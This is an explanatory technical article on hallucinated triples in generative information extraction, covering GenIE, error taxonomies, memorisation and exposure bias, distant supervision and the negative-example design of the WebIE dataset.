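# Hallucination in generative information extraction and the joint training methods that reduce it

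## How a language model writes facts, and when a fact counts as hallucinated

Information extraction turns ordinary text into structured records that a computer can store, search and combine. The usual record is a triple, which states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. From the sentence "Albert Einstein, born in Ulm, Germany, in 1879, was a theoretical physicist", a system might extract (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm) and (Albert Einstein, profession, theoretical physicist). *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows correct and hallucinated triples side by side for a slightly longer version of this sentence. Semantic search, question answering and recommendation systems use large collections of such triples.

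A knowledge base stores identified entities, relations and facts. Wikidata, an open knowledge base that developed alongside Wikipedia, is commonly used in this field and gives every entity a permanent number. Writers use names such as "UK" or "Britain" instead of these numbers, so a system has to work out which entry they mean. A mention span is a stretch of words that refers to an entity, and entity linking means finding mention spans and matching each to its entry. In an example from *WEBIE* (Whitehouse, Vania and colleagues, 2023), a study of extraction from web text, the mention span "UK" is matched to the Wikipedia title "United Kingdom" and then to Wikidata entry Q145.

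Closed extraction requires every entity and relation in the output to come from a given knowledge base. In open extraction, the subject, relation and object are free text, often copied straight from the sentence. Open triples are easier to produce but harder to use. For example, (Einstein, born in, Ulm) and (Albert Einstein, came from, Ulm) may record the same fact, but a program can't count or join them as one fact until both are mapped to the same knowledge base entries. However, closed extraction can't output a fact whose relation is missing from the knowledge base.

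### From a pipeline to a model that writes triples

Older closed systems often worked in stages. One program marked the names in the text, another linked each name to the knowledge base, and a third chose a relation from a fixed list for each pair of linked entities. Engineers can inspect each stage separately, but mistakes in one stage carry over to the next. If the first program misses "Ulm", the later ones cannot recover Einstein's birthplace.

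*GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the stages with a single model that reads the sentence and writes the triples as text, much as a translation model reads English and writes French. The model starts from BART, a language model whose encoder reads the whole input and whose decoder writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A set of triples first has to become a single string. GenIE does this with four special markers, which announce a subject, a relation, an object and the end of a triple. With the markers spelled out as capitalised words, output in this format for the Einstein sentence would look like this:

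> SUBJECT Albert Einstein RELATION place of birth OBJECT Ulm END SUBJECT Albert Einstein RELATION profession OBJECT theoretical physicist END SUBJECT Ulm RELATION country OBJECT Germany END

Facts have no natural order, but a model must write them in sequence, so the training data lists them in a fixed order. Triples whose subject appears earlier in the sentence go first, and triples with the same subject are ordered by where their objects appear. GenIE omits the birth year because it writes only objects that are entities in its catalogue, and a date is a plain value. Josifoski and colleagues left support for such values as an extension.

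Large language models can now extract triples from a prompt, often without training for the task, and commonly return them in a standard format such as JSON. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), they have largely displaced rule-based and open extraction systems on varied, open-domain text. The older systems were deterministic, but they failed on unexpected phrasing and often missed facts spread over several sentences. The change of format matters little for hallucination, because in both cases a model writes facts one token at a time.

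### Training the model and choosing an output

Call the input text x and the output string y, a sequence of n tokens. The model assigns the whole output a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text and on the tokens already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose the output so far is "SUBJECT Albert Einstein RELATION place of birth OBJECT". The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A good extractor gives most of the probability to the first token of "Ulm", some to "Germany", which is also defensible, and a little to wrong answers such as "Munich" or "Zurich".

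Training raises the probability of the reference output, the string of correct triples paired with each training sentence. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p over the reference tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. With natural logarithms, a reference token given a probability of 0.8 adds about 0.22 to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds about 2.30. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has no reference output, so it predicts each token from what it has already written.

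Picking the output is then a search problem. Roughly six million entities and a thousand relations give more than 10¹⁵ possible triples, and a sentence with two facts has more than 10³⁰ possible outputs, too many for any program to score. Beam search keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each by one token, scores the results, keeps the best handful and repeats. GenIE keeps ten and blocks any token that cannot lead to a valid entity or relation name. It also adjusts the scores for length, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, which would otherwise lower the scores of longer outputs.

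Neither the training loss nor the decoding search tests whether the sentence supports a triple. The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the reference string, and decoding searches for a probable string. An extractor therefore writes supported triples to the extent that training has made them probable.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score an extractor against gold triples, the answers that a dataset treats as correct.

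- Precision is the share of the system's triples that match a gold triple.
- Recall is the share of the gold triples that the system produced.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

On Wiki-NRE, a set of Wikipedia sentences with 157 relations, GenIE reached an F1 of 88.2%, against 60.1% for a pipeline that Josifoski and colleagues assembled from strong components. On REBEL, also from Wikipedia but with 857 relations, GenIE scored 68.9% and the pipeline 42.5%. Errors accumulated across the pipeline's stages. The name-finder introduced an error of 18% by missing entities, and the relation stage roughly doubled the error from earlier stages. The comparison somewhat favors GenIE, because the pipeline used a ready-made name-finder and linker without further training on these datasets.

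A triple can lower precision without being a hallucination, because gold data are incomplete. In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) trained a small BART model to extract names and dates from Wikipedia abstracts, then had an expert check its supposed false positives against the abstracts. On average over ten training runs, 70 of the final model's 103 false positives were correct. Whether a triple is hallucinated therefore depends on the source text, and the gold data are only a rough guide.

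### Kinds of wrong triple

A hallucinated triple is an output triple that the source text does not support. The table lists the possibilities for the Einstein sentence, assuming the knowledge base has the relation "place of birth" but not "hailed from".

| Output triple | Kind | True in the world? | Hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm | Supported | Yes | No |
| Albert Einstein, educated at, Heidelberg University | Entity absent from the text | No | Yes |
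| Albert Einstein, place of death, Ulm | Unsupported relation between entities that are present | No | Yes |
| Ulm, place of birth, Albert Einstein | Distorted fact | No | Yes |
| Albert Einstein, hailed from, Ulm | Schema violation | Yes | No |
| Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss | True but unstated | Yes | Yes |

An entity that is absent from the text is often the easiest addition to catch, because a search for its name will usually reveal the problem, though a naive search would also reject "United Kingdom" where the writer used "UK". Subtler additions extend something that is in the text. Ringwald and colleagues describe an "abusive completion", in which the text gives only part of a value and the model fills in the rest, such as by expanding a year into a full date. Their improved models did this more often than they invented a value outright. An extractor that expanded Einstein's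 "1879" to 14 March 1879 would be correct, but it would have added a day and month that the sentence doesn't contain.

Searching the text for the extracted names cannot catch an unsupported relation, because both entities do appear in the text. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) tested a language model on SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts. The model was reasonably accurate on pairs of entities that the text related, but it frequently asserted a relation between pairs that the text did not relate. A model can also choose the wrong relation for two entities that are related. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports that a model labelled the link between Mozart and Salzburg "notable work" when the correct relation was place of birth.

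A distorted fact misstates something the text does contain, often by reversing the direction of a relation. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of triples as it researches a question on the web. In one case, the extractor wrote that media misrepresentation "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people, when the causation ran the other way. Of 6,014 triples from the system's first round of updates, 2.4% were anomalous: 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no grounding, and 0.27% were distortions. These rates are low, but they describe open extraction from evidence that a language model had already selected as useful, which is easier than extraction from raw web text.

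Much of the literature instead sorts hallucinations into two classes, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. The split works for Heidelberg University (extrinsic) and the reversed birthplace (intrinsic), but it is harder to apply to Einstein's death in Ulm, where both names come from the sentence and only the link between them is new. Maynez and colleagues would probably call that intrinsic, since they classed the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the article did not confirm it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the intrinsic label for contradictions, which would exclude this case because the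 Einstein sentence does not contradict a death in Ulm.

A schema violation is a different fault. The schema, or ontology, lists the relations a knowledge base permits and the types of entity each can join. *LEC-KG* (2026) reports that language models violate the schema even when the prompt includes it, mostly by paraphrasing a permitted relation. For example, the sentence supports the claim that Einstein hailed from Ulm, but the schema has no "hailed from" relation. The Swiss nationality triple can satisfy the schema but has no basis in the text.

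Some metric names blur this difference. Text2KGBench, the benchmark that Tiwari and colleagues use, defines "relation hallucination" as the share of triples whose relation is not in the ontology. Their system's score on this measure rose to 0.21 for sentences about space. When they examined the failures, they found sentences that expressed relations missing from the ontology, so the benchmark had counted otherwise valid extractions as hallucinated.

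### Why a true fact can still be a hallucination

If an extractor reads the sentence about Ulm and writes that Einstein held Swiss nationality, the triple is factual because it is true in the world, but it is not faithful because the source does not support it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. It also notes that some researchers use "factual" for agreement with the source, which makes the two words hard to tell apart in older papers.

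Valjakka and colleagues formally define the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness for answers that a grader compares with a reference text. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is hallucinated only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. The Swiss triple is hallucinated only under the faithfulness criterion. Valjakka and colleagues argue that general question-answering benchmarks are often meant to measure factual correctness but accidentally label answers for faithfulness, which penalises correct answers for adding detail. They exempt tasks where the output is supposed to be based on given evidence, and extraction is such a task.

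A triple extracted from a document usually serves as a record of what that document contains, so adding a true fact that the document doesn't state is harder to justify in a triple than in a summary. Maynez and colleagues make a reasonable case for such additions in summaries, where the reader wants to understand an event and a good human summariser also draws on background knowledge. But if ten pages about Einstein never mention his nationality and an extractor adds "Swiss" to the triples from each, the knowledge base now shows ten sources for a fact that none of them supports. The record should also preserve a source's errors and its disagreements with received opinion. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. "Water is odorless" would be a hallucination as a report of that passage, although it is true.

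Tolerating additions is also risky because true and false ones look alike. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Those models were small by current standards, and the same study found that pretraining raised the share of additions that were true, so the error rate for a current model is probably much lower. A lower error rate weakens the case against tolerating additions, but it makes the remaining errors harder to find, because a checker can no longer assume that an addition is wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four large models could identify unsupported statements in summaries. The best reached an F1 of only 0.67. One of the two main weaknesses was that the models tended to accept statements that were true but absent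 from the source, because the statements matched what they had learned in training.

A document can support a fact without stating it word for word. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations, and Whitehouse and colleagues likewise accept "London, UK" as support for a location relation. By that standard, (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Germany) is faithful, although it requires a small inference from "Ulm, Germany". (Albert Einstein, nationality, German) is harder to judge. Birth in Germany makes German nationality likely but not certain, so two careful annotators could reasonably label that triple differently.

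## Why the model writes entities and relations the text does not support

Four causes in the model and its training objective can make an unsupported triple more probable than the correct output: facts stored during pretraining, mistakes that make further mistakes likely, names that suggest a relation on their own, and a training target that never marks which words in the text an entity comes from. Researchers have tested the effects of stored facts and suggestive names directly by changing the names or the text and seeing how the output changes. The case for the other two rests more on reasoning and on remedies that worked. Training data adds to the problem when its labels are wrong or when every sentence contains a fact to extract.

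### Facts stored in pretraining

Before a language model learns to extract, it learns to predict words in a very large body of text, and it retains many facts from that text. Given "The capital of Hungary is", it will probably continue with "Budapest". These facts affect the model's predictions during extraction. Suppose the input sentence is "Albert Einstein lectured in Zurich", and the model has already written "SUBJECT Albert Einstein RELATION place of birth OBJECT". "Ulm" is now a likely continuation, even though the sentence does not give his birthplace.

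One way to measure this effect is to make the text disagree with what the model has stored. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, did so with Re-TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with relations. They took pairs of entities whose relation the model could name without any text. They then put each pair into a sentence that expressed a different relation between entities of the same types. A faithful model should report the new relation. The memorisation ratio measures how often it reports the old one instead:

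memorisation ratio = old answers ÷ (old answers + new answers)

GPT-3.5 gave the old relation 21.5% of the time and the new one 73.9%, so the old relation made up 22.5% of the answers that gave either one. For Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, that share was 81.6%. It fell to 16.2% when the prompt included worked examples with altered facts, so the small model could often use the sentence but did not do so by default.

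A text more often omits a fact than contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about recent news, gave it retrieved documents, and included "I don't know" as an option. The model answered correctly whenever the documents contained the answer, but chose "I don't know" only 30.6% of the time when they didn't. The news was newer than the model's training data, so many of its other answers were probably guesses rather than recalled facts.

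Models behave similarly when they extract information from technical documents. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) found that larger models had higher F1 scores, but that every model tended to supply a plausible value when the document had none. Every model scored an F1 of zero on mean and peak annual flow, two fields that the documents consistently lacked. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), models extracted laboratory steps that the human annotators had left out because the text only implied them. The study attributes these additions to the models' knowledge of typical procedures. This is plausible, but a model could also infer a missing step from the rest of the passage.

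In their web experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues trained BART from both pretrained and random weights, which allows a rough check of pretraining's role. When the training data was REBEL, in which every sentence contains a fact, both versions wrote triples for every fact-free web sentence in the test. The failure therefore doesn't require knowledge from pretraining, though that knowledge may still contribute. After training on REBEL and WebIE together, the randomly initialised model correctly wrote nothing for 87% of fact-free sentences, compared with 76% for the pretrained one. However, the pretrained model also found more of the real facts (78% recall against 64%), so it may simply have been more likely to write triples in general.

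Larger models are not clearly less prone to this problem. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) found that the memorisation ratio rose with model size, up to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In Zhou and colleagues' question-answering tests, larger models updated their answers more readily when the text disagreed, if only questions they could answer from memory were counted. Over all questions, they gave more memorised answers, apparently because they had memorised more.

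Newer evidence also suggests that larger models rely more on memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the fact. Across six kinds of fact, larger models tended to use the memorised answer more often (correlation 0.53). This is partly because some small models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test and so had nothing to recall. But the correlation was still 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which nearly all the models above a billion parameters could recall well. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect, lowering reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raising it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the biggest commercial systems.

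These results come from question answering, and models may follow the text more readily in extraction. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question alone changed reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Replacing the single false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the text more, and an extractor normally reads fluent passages. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when the text conflicted with its stored knowledge, except on tasks that require no knowledge. Copying a name from a sentence is close to such a task, but closed extraction requires stored knowledge to turn "UK" into "United Kingdom".

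Longer input may also increase the risk. In *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), models relied more on stored knowledge as the context contradicting it grew longer, which would make a whole web page riskier than a sentence. According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), some studies find that models rely too heavily on stored knowledge, while others find that they mostly follow the supplied documents.

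### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training with teacher forcing, where the model always predicts the next token from a correct partial output, and inference, where the partial output is the model's own and may contain errors.

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Einstein was born in Ulm", and the model writes the subject as Alfred Einstein, a musicologist with the same surname. The probability of the triple is a product of three parts:

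p(triple | text) = p(subject | text) × p(relation | subject, text) × p(object | subject, relation, text)

The model now predicts the second and third parts of the triple from the wrong subject. In training, "SUBJECT Alfred Einstein" appeared only before facts about the musicologist, so it makes "profession" and "musicologist" more likely. It also makes the model more likely to give the birthplace as Munich, where he was born. The input sentence still favors Ulm, but the model never saw a wrong subject in training, so it had no chance to learn to discount one. Even if it writes "Ulm", the triple attaches that birthplace to the wrong person.

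Longer outputs would contain more errors even if one mistake did not make later ones more likely. Suppose a model makes three choices per triple and gets each right 97% of the time, with independent errors. It then has a 63% chance of writing five triples without a mistake, and the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to length. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) showed, with a theoretical bound and experiments, that errors in general text generation grow faster than length.

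The main evidence for triples comes from *Minimize Exposure Bias of Seq2Seq Models in Joint Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares a model that writes all its triples in one sequence with a new design that builds each triple separately in three steps and imposes no order among triples. On DuIE, a Chinese dataset, the sequential model's F1 fell from about 70% to about 40% on sentences with more than two triples. The new design improved as the number of triples rose, and so did an older method that scores pairs of tokens without writing a sequence. Sentences with many triples were therefore not harder in themselves, which is fairly good evidence that sequential writing caused the drop.

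The same pattern did not appear on NYT, a dataset of news sentences. Zhang and colleagues noticed that 90% of NYT's test triples also occurred in its training set, compared with 30% for DuIE, and suspected that models were scoring well by memorising them. When they rebuilt the NYT split to check, the sequential model reached an F1 of 90.6% on triples seen in training and only 58.8% on new ones. They attribute the gap to exposure bias, but ordinary memorisation would produce the same gap, and their own design reached only 63.1% on the new triples. Precision, which reflects hallucination more directly than F1 does, was 61.6% on new triples for the sequential model and 69.5% for theirs.

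Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Structure Generation for Universal Information Extraction*, cite exposure bias as their reason for training an extractor to reject types that are absent from the text. This training raised precision by 13 points on average. The gain also gives some support to the exposure bias explanation but doesn't confirm it, because learning to reject absent types should reduce false extractions whatever their cause.

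Zhang and colleagues used small recurrent networks, an older design than the models now common in extraction, so their results do not show how exposure bias changes with model size. A more accurate model should make fewer initial errors for its later output to build on. But it would still condition on any wrong subject it wrote, and might produce a more convincing set of facts about the wrong person.

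### Names that suggest a relation by themselves

A model can also learn to associate certain names, or names of a certain form, with a certain relation. It may then predict the relation from the names alone, even when the sentence rules it out. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* describes a case in which the worked examples in the prompt led a model to associate "POS tagging" and "named entity recognition", two language-processing tasks, with the relation "compare". The model then applied that label to "We apply the model to POS tagging instead of named entity recognition tasks", where the correct answer was no relation.

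Names that often appear together are often related in fact, so this cause overlaps with stored knowledge. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in that context. The model answered "founder". It answered "visitor" after each name was replaced with a placeholder that could stand for any of three similar people or companies.

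Researchers can isolate the effect of entity names by hiding the rest of the sentence, as *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) did. If the prediction stays the same, the model did not need the rest of the sentence to make it. The review *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) found that, in some cases, models did better with only the two names than with the sentence when its names were masked.

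Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) report in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* that names alone pointed to the correct relation in more than 70% of examples in the TACRED family of datasets. TACRED's 15,509 test examples share only 420 different subject names. The team replaced the names of people and organisations with random Wikipedia names of the same type, which should leave the relation unchanged. The F1 of two strong models fell sharply, from 72.7% to 45.0% for LUKE and from 74.6% to 49.3% for IRE.

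Those falls are larger than a user would normally see, because the procedure kept replacing names, for up to 200 rounds, in examples that the model still got right. After the replacements, a version of IRE that was given only the types of the entities, such as "person", did better than the version that was given their names. The types-only version scored 60.9% before the replacements and 61.3% after.

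Hiding names also removes legitimate evidence, so it is not a general solution. The name "JFK International Airport" shows that the entity is a place, which rules out many relations. *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020) found that models based their predictions mainly on context, and that the information they took from names was mostly about type. When Wang, Mo and colleagues removed this information by leaving their placeholders undefined, GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio fell to zero, but its F1 was only 37.9%, compared with 71.8% when the prompt listed example entities for each placeholder.

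Most of these experiments used classifiers, which receive two marked entities and choose a label. The study with the "POS tagging" example gave language models the same kind of task. The table shows its SciERC results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, as the share of unrelated pairs for which each model asserted a relation.

| Method | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 96.9% | 86.9% |
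| Worked examples in the prompt | 68.9% | 33.4% |
| Further training on labelled examples | 56.8% | 10.8% |

Model size alone helped little, but the larger model benefited much more from examples and training. The rates include false relations from all causes, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from weaker associations between names. The study attributes part of the problem to these associations and modified the model's reward to counter them.

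### No link between an entity and its source words

In the standard output format, a triple contains the knowledge base's name for an entity rather than the words that refer to it in the text. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that this makes an entity hard to trace, especially when the model has invented it.

The training loss also does not measure whether the model relied on the text. Suppose two models each give "Ulm" a probability of 0.9 as Einstein's birthplace. One relies on the word "Ulm" in the sentence, while the other would have given the same probability with that word deleted. Both predictions add about 0.11 to the loss, so training does not favor the model that used the evidence. The difference matters when a sentence about Einstein omits his birthplace, because the second model can still write "Ulm".

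Lu and colleagues pretrained their extractor on Wikipedia sentences paired with Wikidata facts. They observed that the model memorised the triples when the prompt listed only the entity and relation types present in the text. They added absent types to the prompts to prevent this, but give no figures for the memorisation.

The loss can reward an unsupported triple if the reference answer contains it. In *Contrastive Triple Extraction with Generative Transformer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2020) discuss a sentence stating that Donald Trump was raised in Queens. They warn that a model might extract (Trump, born in, Queens), which the sentence does not directly support. Yet a table in the same paper lists it among the correct answers. A model trained on this example would lower its loss by generating that triple.

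None of these studies isolates the missing link as a cause. Whitehouse and colleagues trained models to identify mention spans as well as write triples, and they "posit" that this directs attention to the relevant words. Extraction scores on web text improved, but the scores do not measure whether the models used those words. The extra task might have helped in another way, such as by improving the choice between entities with similar names.

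A model that must copy entities from the sentence cannot name one that is absent, but it can still get the relation wrong. Zhang and colleagues' model selects the start and end of each entity in the text, yet about 30% of its triples in the test on new NYT facts did not match the reference. Some of those triples may have been correct, because NYT's labels were generated automatically and are incomplete.

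Large language models can return source words when prompted, but not always accurately. In the zeolite study, models were good at classifying the type of a laboratory event but much weaker at identifying the exact words that expressed it, even when given worked examples. They tended to select whole phrases or clauses instead.

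## Building training data from web text, including sentences with no facts

Extraction models learn to reproduce wrong labels in their training data, and they never learn to return an empty output if every training sentence contains a fact. Both problems are common in extraction datasets because labelling millions of sentences by hand is too expensive, so most large datasets rely on automatic labels.

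### Labels copied from a knowledge base

Distant supervision labels sentences automatically. A program finds two entities in a sentence, looks up their relations in a knowledge base, and records each one as a correct triple. For "Einstein was born in Ulm", this gives (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm). But the program would attach the same triple to "Ulm named a street after Albert Einstein", because it checks only that both entities are present. The second sentence does not state the birthplace, so a model can predict the label only by recalling the fact or guessing from the names. Training on this false label teaches it to rely more on both.

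Labels can also be missing. No knowledge base is complete, so a sentence may state a fact that the lookup doesn't return. Training then penalises the model for extracting a triple that the sentence supports.

Wikipedia suits distant supervision because its hyperlinks already mark many entities and identify their entries. REBEL, the largest such dataset when Whitehouse and colleagues wrote, has about 3.1 million sentences and 10.3 million triples. Its builders removed many false labels but included no sentences without facts. However, when Whitehouse and colleagues ran distant supervision on C4, a large public collection of web pages, they found triples in fewer than 15% of sentences. *M-BRe* (2025), which used language models to look for training examples in 4,401 unlabelled sentences, also found that its target relations were very sparse.

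### Text written to match the labels

Developers can also start with triples and have a language model write a sentence that states them. GPT-3.5 wrote the text for one such dataset, Wiki-cIE, which has 1.8 million examples. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) note in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* that models trained on Wiki-cIE did significantly better than those trained on REBEL.

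The weakness of this approach is that the language model may add facts of its own. Given the triple (Ted, lives in, New York), it might write that Ted lives in New York, "which has a population of 8.4 million inhabitants". The hallucination is then in the training text, and the labels omit a fact that the text states. Rogulsky and colleagues call an added fact relevant if its relation is one the extractor should find, and irrelevant otherwise.

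To measure the damage, they trained an extraction model called PFN on several versions of WebNLG, a dataset of short texts paired with triples. They tested each trained model on the same clean test set.

| Change to the training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| One label removed from each text that had at least two | 91.4% | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| An unrelated text appended without its labels | 93.1% | 73.0% | 81.4% |
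| Irrelevant details added by Llama 2 | 92.6% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

Relevant additions cut recall by 19 to 20 points but barely changed precision. PFN had learned to omit facts rather than invent them. Irrelevant additions, such as the area codes of Akron, Ohio, did little harm because the model learns to ignore relations outside its list anyway.

A second experiment used whole documents. DocRED and its corrected successor Re-DocRED contain the same 3,053 training documents, but DocRED has an average of 12.5 labelled triples per document and Re-DocRED has 28.1. Rogulsky and colleagues trained a model called DREEAM on each and tested both versions on Re-DocRED. The version trained on DocRED's incomplete labels had lower recall than the one trained on Re-DocRED (29.6% against 68.8%) but higher precision (94.9% against 89.9%).

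These results probably carry over to synthetic data, but they are partly simulated. The DocRED documents come from Wikipedia, and the relevant additions to WebNLG were made by deleting labels or joining texts. PFN and DREEAM also score possible relations instead of writing triples as text. More importantly for hallucination, the study did not test labels that the text does not support. Distant supervision produces such labels, as in the street-name example, and they should lower precision because training rewards the model for writing unsupported triples.

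Rogulsky and colleagues detected additions fairly reliably with an entailment model, which scores whether one passage implies another. They joined a text's triples with "and", then used the model to check whether the result implied the whole text. If it didn't, the text probably contained information missing from the triples. On 8,000 texts, half of them with additions, the best model reached an F1 of 92.2%. A simpler method, which looked for names in the text that were missing from the triples, reached 83.8%.

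### How Whitehouse and colleagues built WebIE

WebIE applies distant supervision to the web, then uses an entailment model to remove false labels. Whitehouse and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They kept English pages in C4 from its 200 most frequent web domains, which range from newspapers to eBay and Stack Overflow. They sampled one million documents, split them into sentences and dropped any sentence under ten words, leaving about 20 million.
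2. They ran ReFinED, an entity linking model, on these sentences. It also marked dates, which they shortened to the year.
3. They looked up each pair of entities in a September 2022 copy of Wikidata, which gave 4.8 million triples.
4. They applied an entailment filter, which kept 2.1 million of those triples, or 44%.
5. They added sentences without triples until these made up half of the final 1.6 million sentences.

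Mistakes in the second step can lead to wrong labels. In one sentence about reforming the "EU ETS", the European Union's emissions trading system, ReFinED linked "ETS" to ETSI, a telecommunications standards body. Distant supervision would then look up facts about ETSI instead of the trading system.

A sentence from the website of NPR, the American radio network, shows how the filter works. It opens with a date, followed by "Gainsbourg, the daughter of Serge Gainsbourg, is a cultivated enigma". ReFinED links "Gainsbourg" to the actress Charlotte Gainsbourg and "Serge Gainsbourg" to her father, a singer. Wikidata lists her as his child, so distant supervision proposes the triple (Serge Gainsbourg, child, Charlotte Gainsbourg).

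A hand-written template turns this triple into a plain sentence, such as "Serge Gainsbourg has a child, Charlotte Gainsbourg". The entailment model then estimates the probability that the NPR sentence (the premise) implies the template sentence (the hypothesis). If a relation has several templates, the highest score counts. The filter keeps triples that score above 0.7. This one might score 0.97, because the word "daughter" directly expresses the relation.

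If another page contained "Gainsbourg sang two songs by Serge Gainsbourg", distant supervision would propose the same triple, because the entities are the same. The template would produce the same hypothesis, but the new premise gives no evidence that Serge was her father. A good entailment model would give this premise and hypothesis a low score, perhaps 0.1, and the filter would discard the triple even though it is true. The filter therefore tests whether a label is faithful to its sentence, which distant supervision alone does not.

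The filter tests whether the text implies the triple, whereas Rogulsky and colleagues tested whether the triples imply the text. The filter can remove unsupported labels but can't detect missing ones. It may also share some of the extractor's weaknesses, because the entailment model is itself a pretrained language model and a familiar fact or a shared surname could raise its score. Crowd workers later accepted 92.1% of about 21,000 filtered triples, which suggests that roughly one label in twelve was still wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report how many supported triples the filter discarded. A higher threshold would remove more false labels but also more true ones, and Rogulsky and colleagues' results suggest that losing true labels would reduce recall.

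### Sentences with no facts

A negative example is a training or test sentence whose correct output is empty. After filtering, fewer than 10% of the original web sentences still had a triple, so there were plenty to choose from. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled equally from two groups:

- Sentences with no more than one entity, such as "Einstein was in a good mood that morning".
- Sentences with two or more entities but no relation between them, such as "A visitor to Tokyo was reading a biography of Einstein".

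Negative examples with several entities should be harder, because the model has to recognise that the relation is missing even though the sentence names enough entities to form a triple. They are also more likely to be mislabelled. If a sentence states a fact that Wikidata lacks, it can enter the dataset as a negative example and teach the model to omit that fact. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata is incomplete but still expect trained models to find new facts.

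When the training data includes negative examples, the model has to learn to start its output with the marker that opens a subject if the sentence contains facts, and with the marker that ends the output if it doesn't. Every reference output in REBEL opens with a subject, so a model trained on it can minimise its loss on the first token by giving the subject marker a probability close to 1, whatever the sentence contains.

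Suppose instead that a share q of the training examples is negative, and the model gives the end marker a probability p of coming first. If the model had no way of telling the sentences apart, its average loss on the first token would be

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. With no negative examples, the model learns never to stop at the start. With half of them negative, it would begin from even odds. It can then lower its loss further by learning which features of a sentence indicate a fact, because that lets it raise p for some sentences and lower it for others. Training on REBEL alone gives it no reason to learn this distinction.

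### Training on REBEL, WebIE or both

Negative accuracy is the share of negative examples for which the model outputs nothing. Whitehouse and colleagues report it alongside precision, recall and F1 for models trained on REBEL, on WebIE, and on both. The table shows results for the pretrained version of BART on the full WebIE test set, with decoding restricted to valid entity and relation names. The last column gives F1 on the REBEL test set.

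| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Negative accuracy | F1 on REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 15.24% | 39.30% | 21.96% | 0% | 71.14% |
| WebIE | 57.92% | 74.19% | 64.91% | 87.99% | 39.08% |
| Both | 54.63% | 78.43% | 64.40% | 76.43% | 71.87% |

Restricted decoding did not cause the REBEL model's 0% negative accuracy, because it allowed an empty output, and accuracy was only 2.28% without it. Recall divided by precision gives the number of triples a model wrote per gold triple, which was about 2.6 for the REBEL model and 1.3 for the WebIE model.

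A lack of negative examples explains only part of the REBEL model's low score. Its F1 was about 20% even on web sentences that contained facts, so it was also poorly suited to web text or to WebIE's labels. The WebIE model also transferred poorly to REBEL, scoring 39.08%. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report training a model on WebIE without its negative half, which would be needed to isolate the effect of negative examples.

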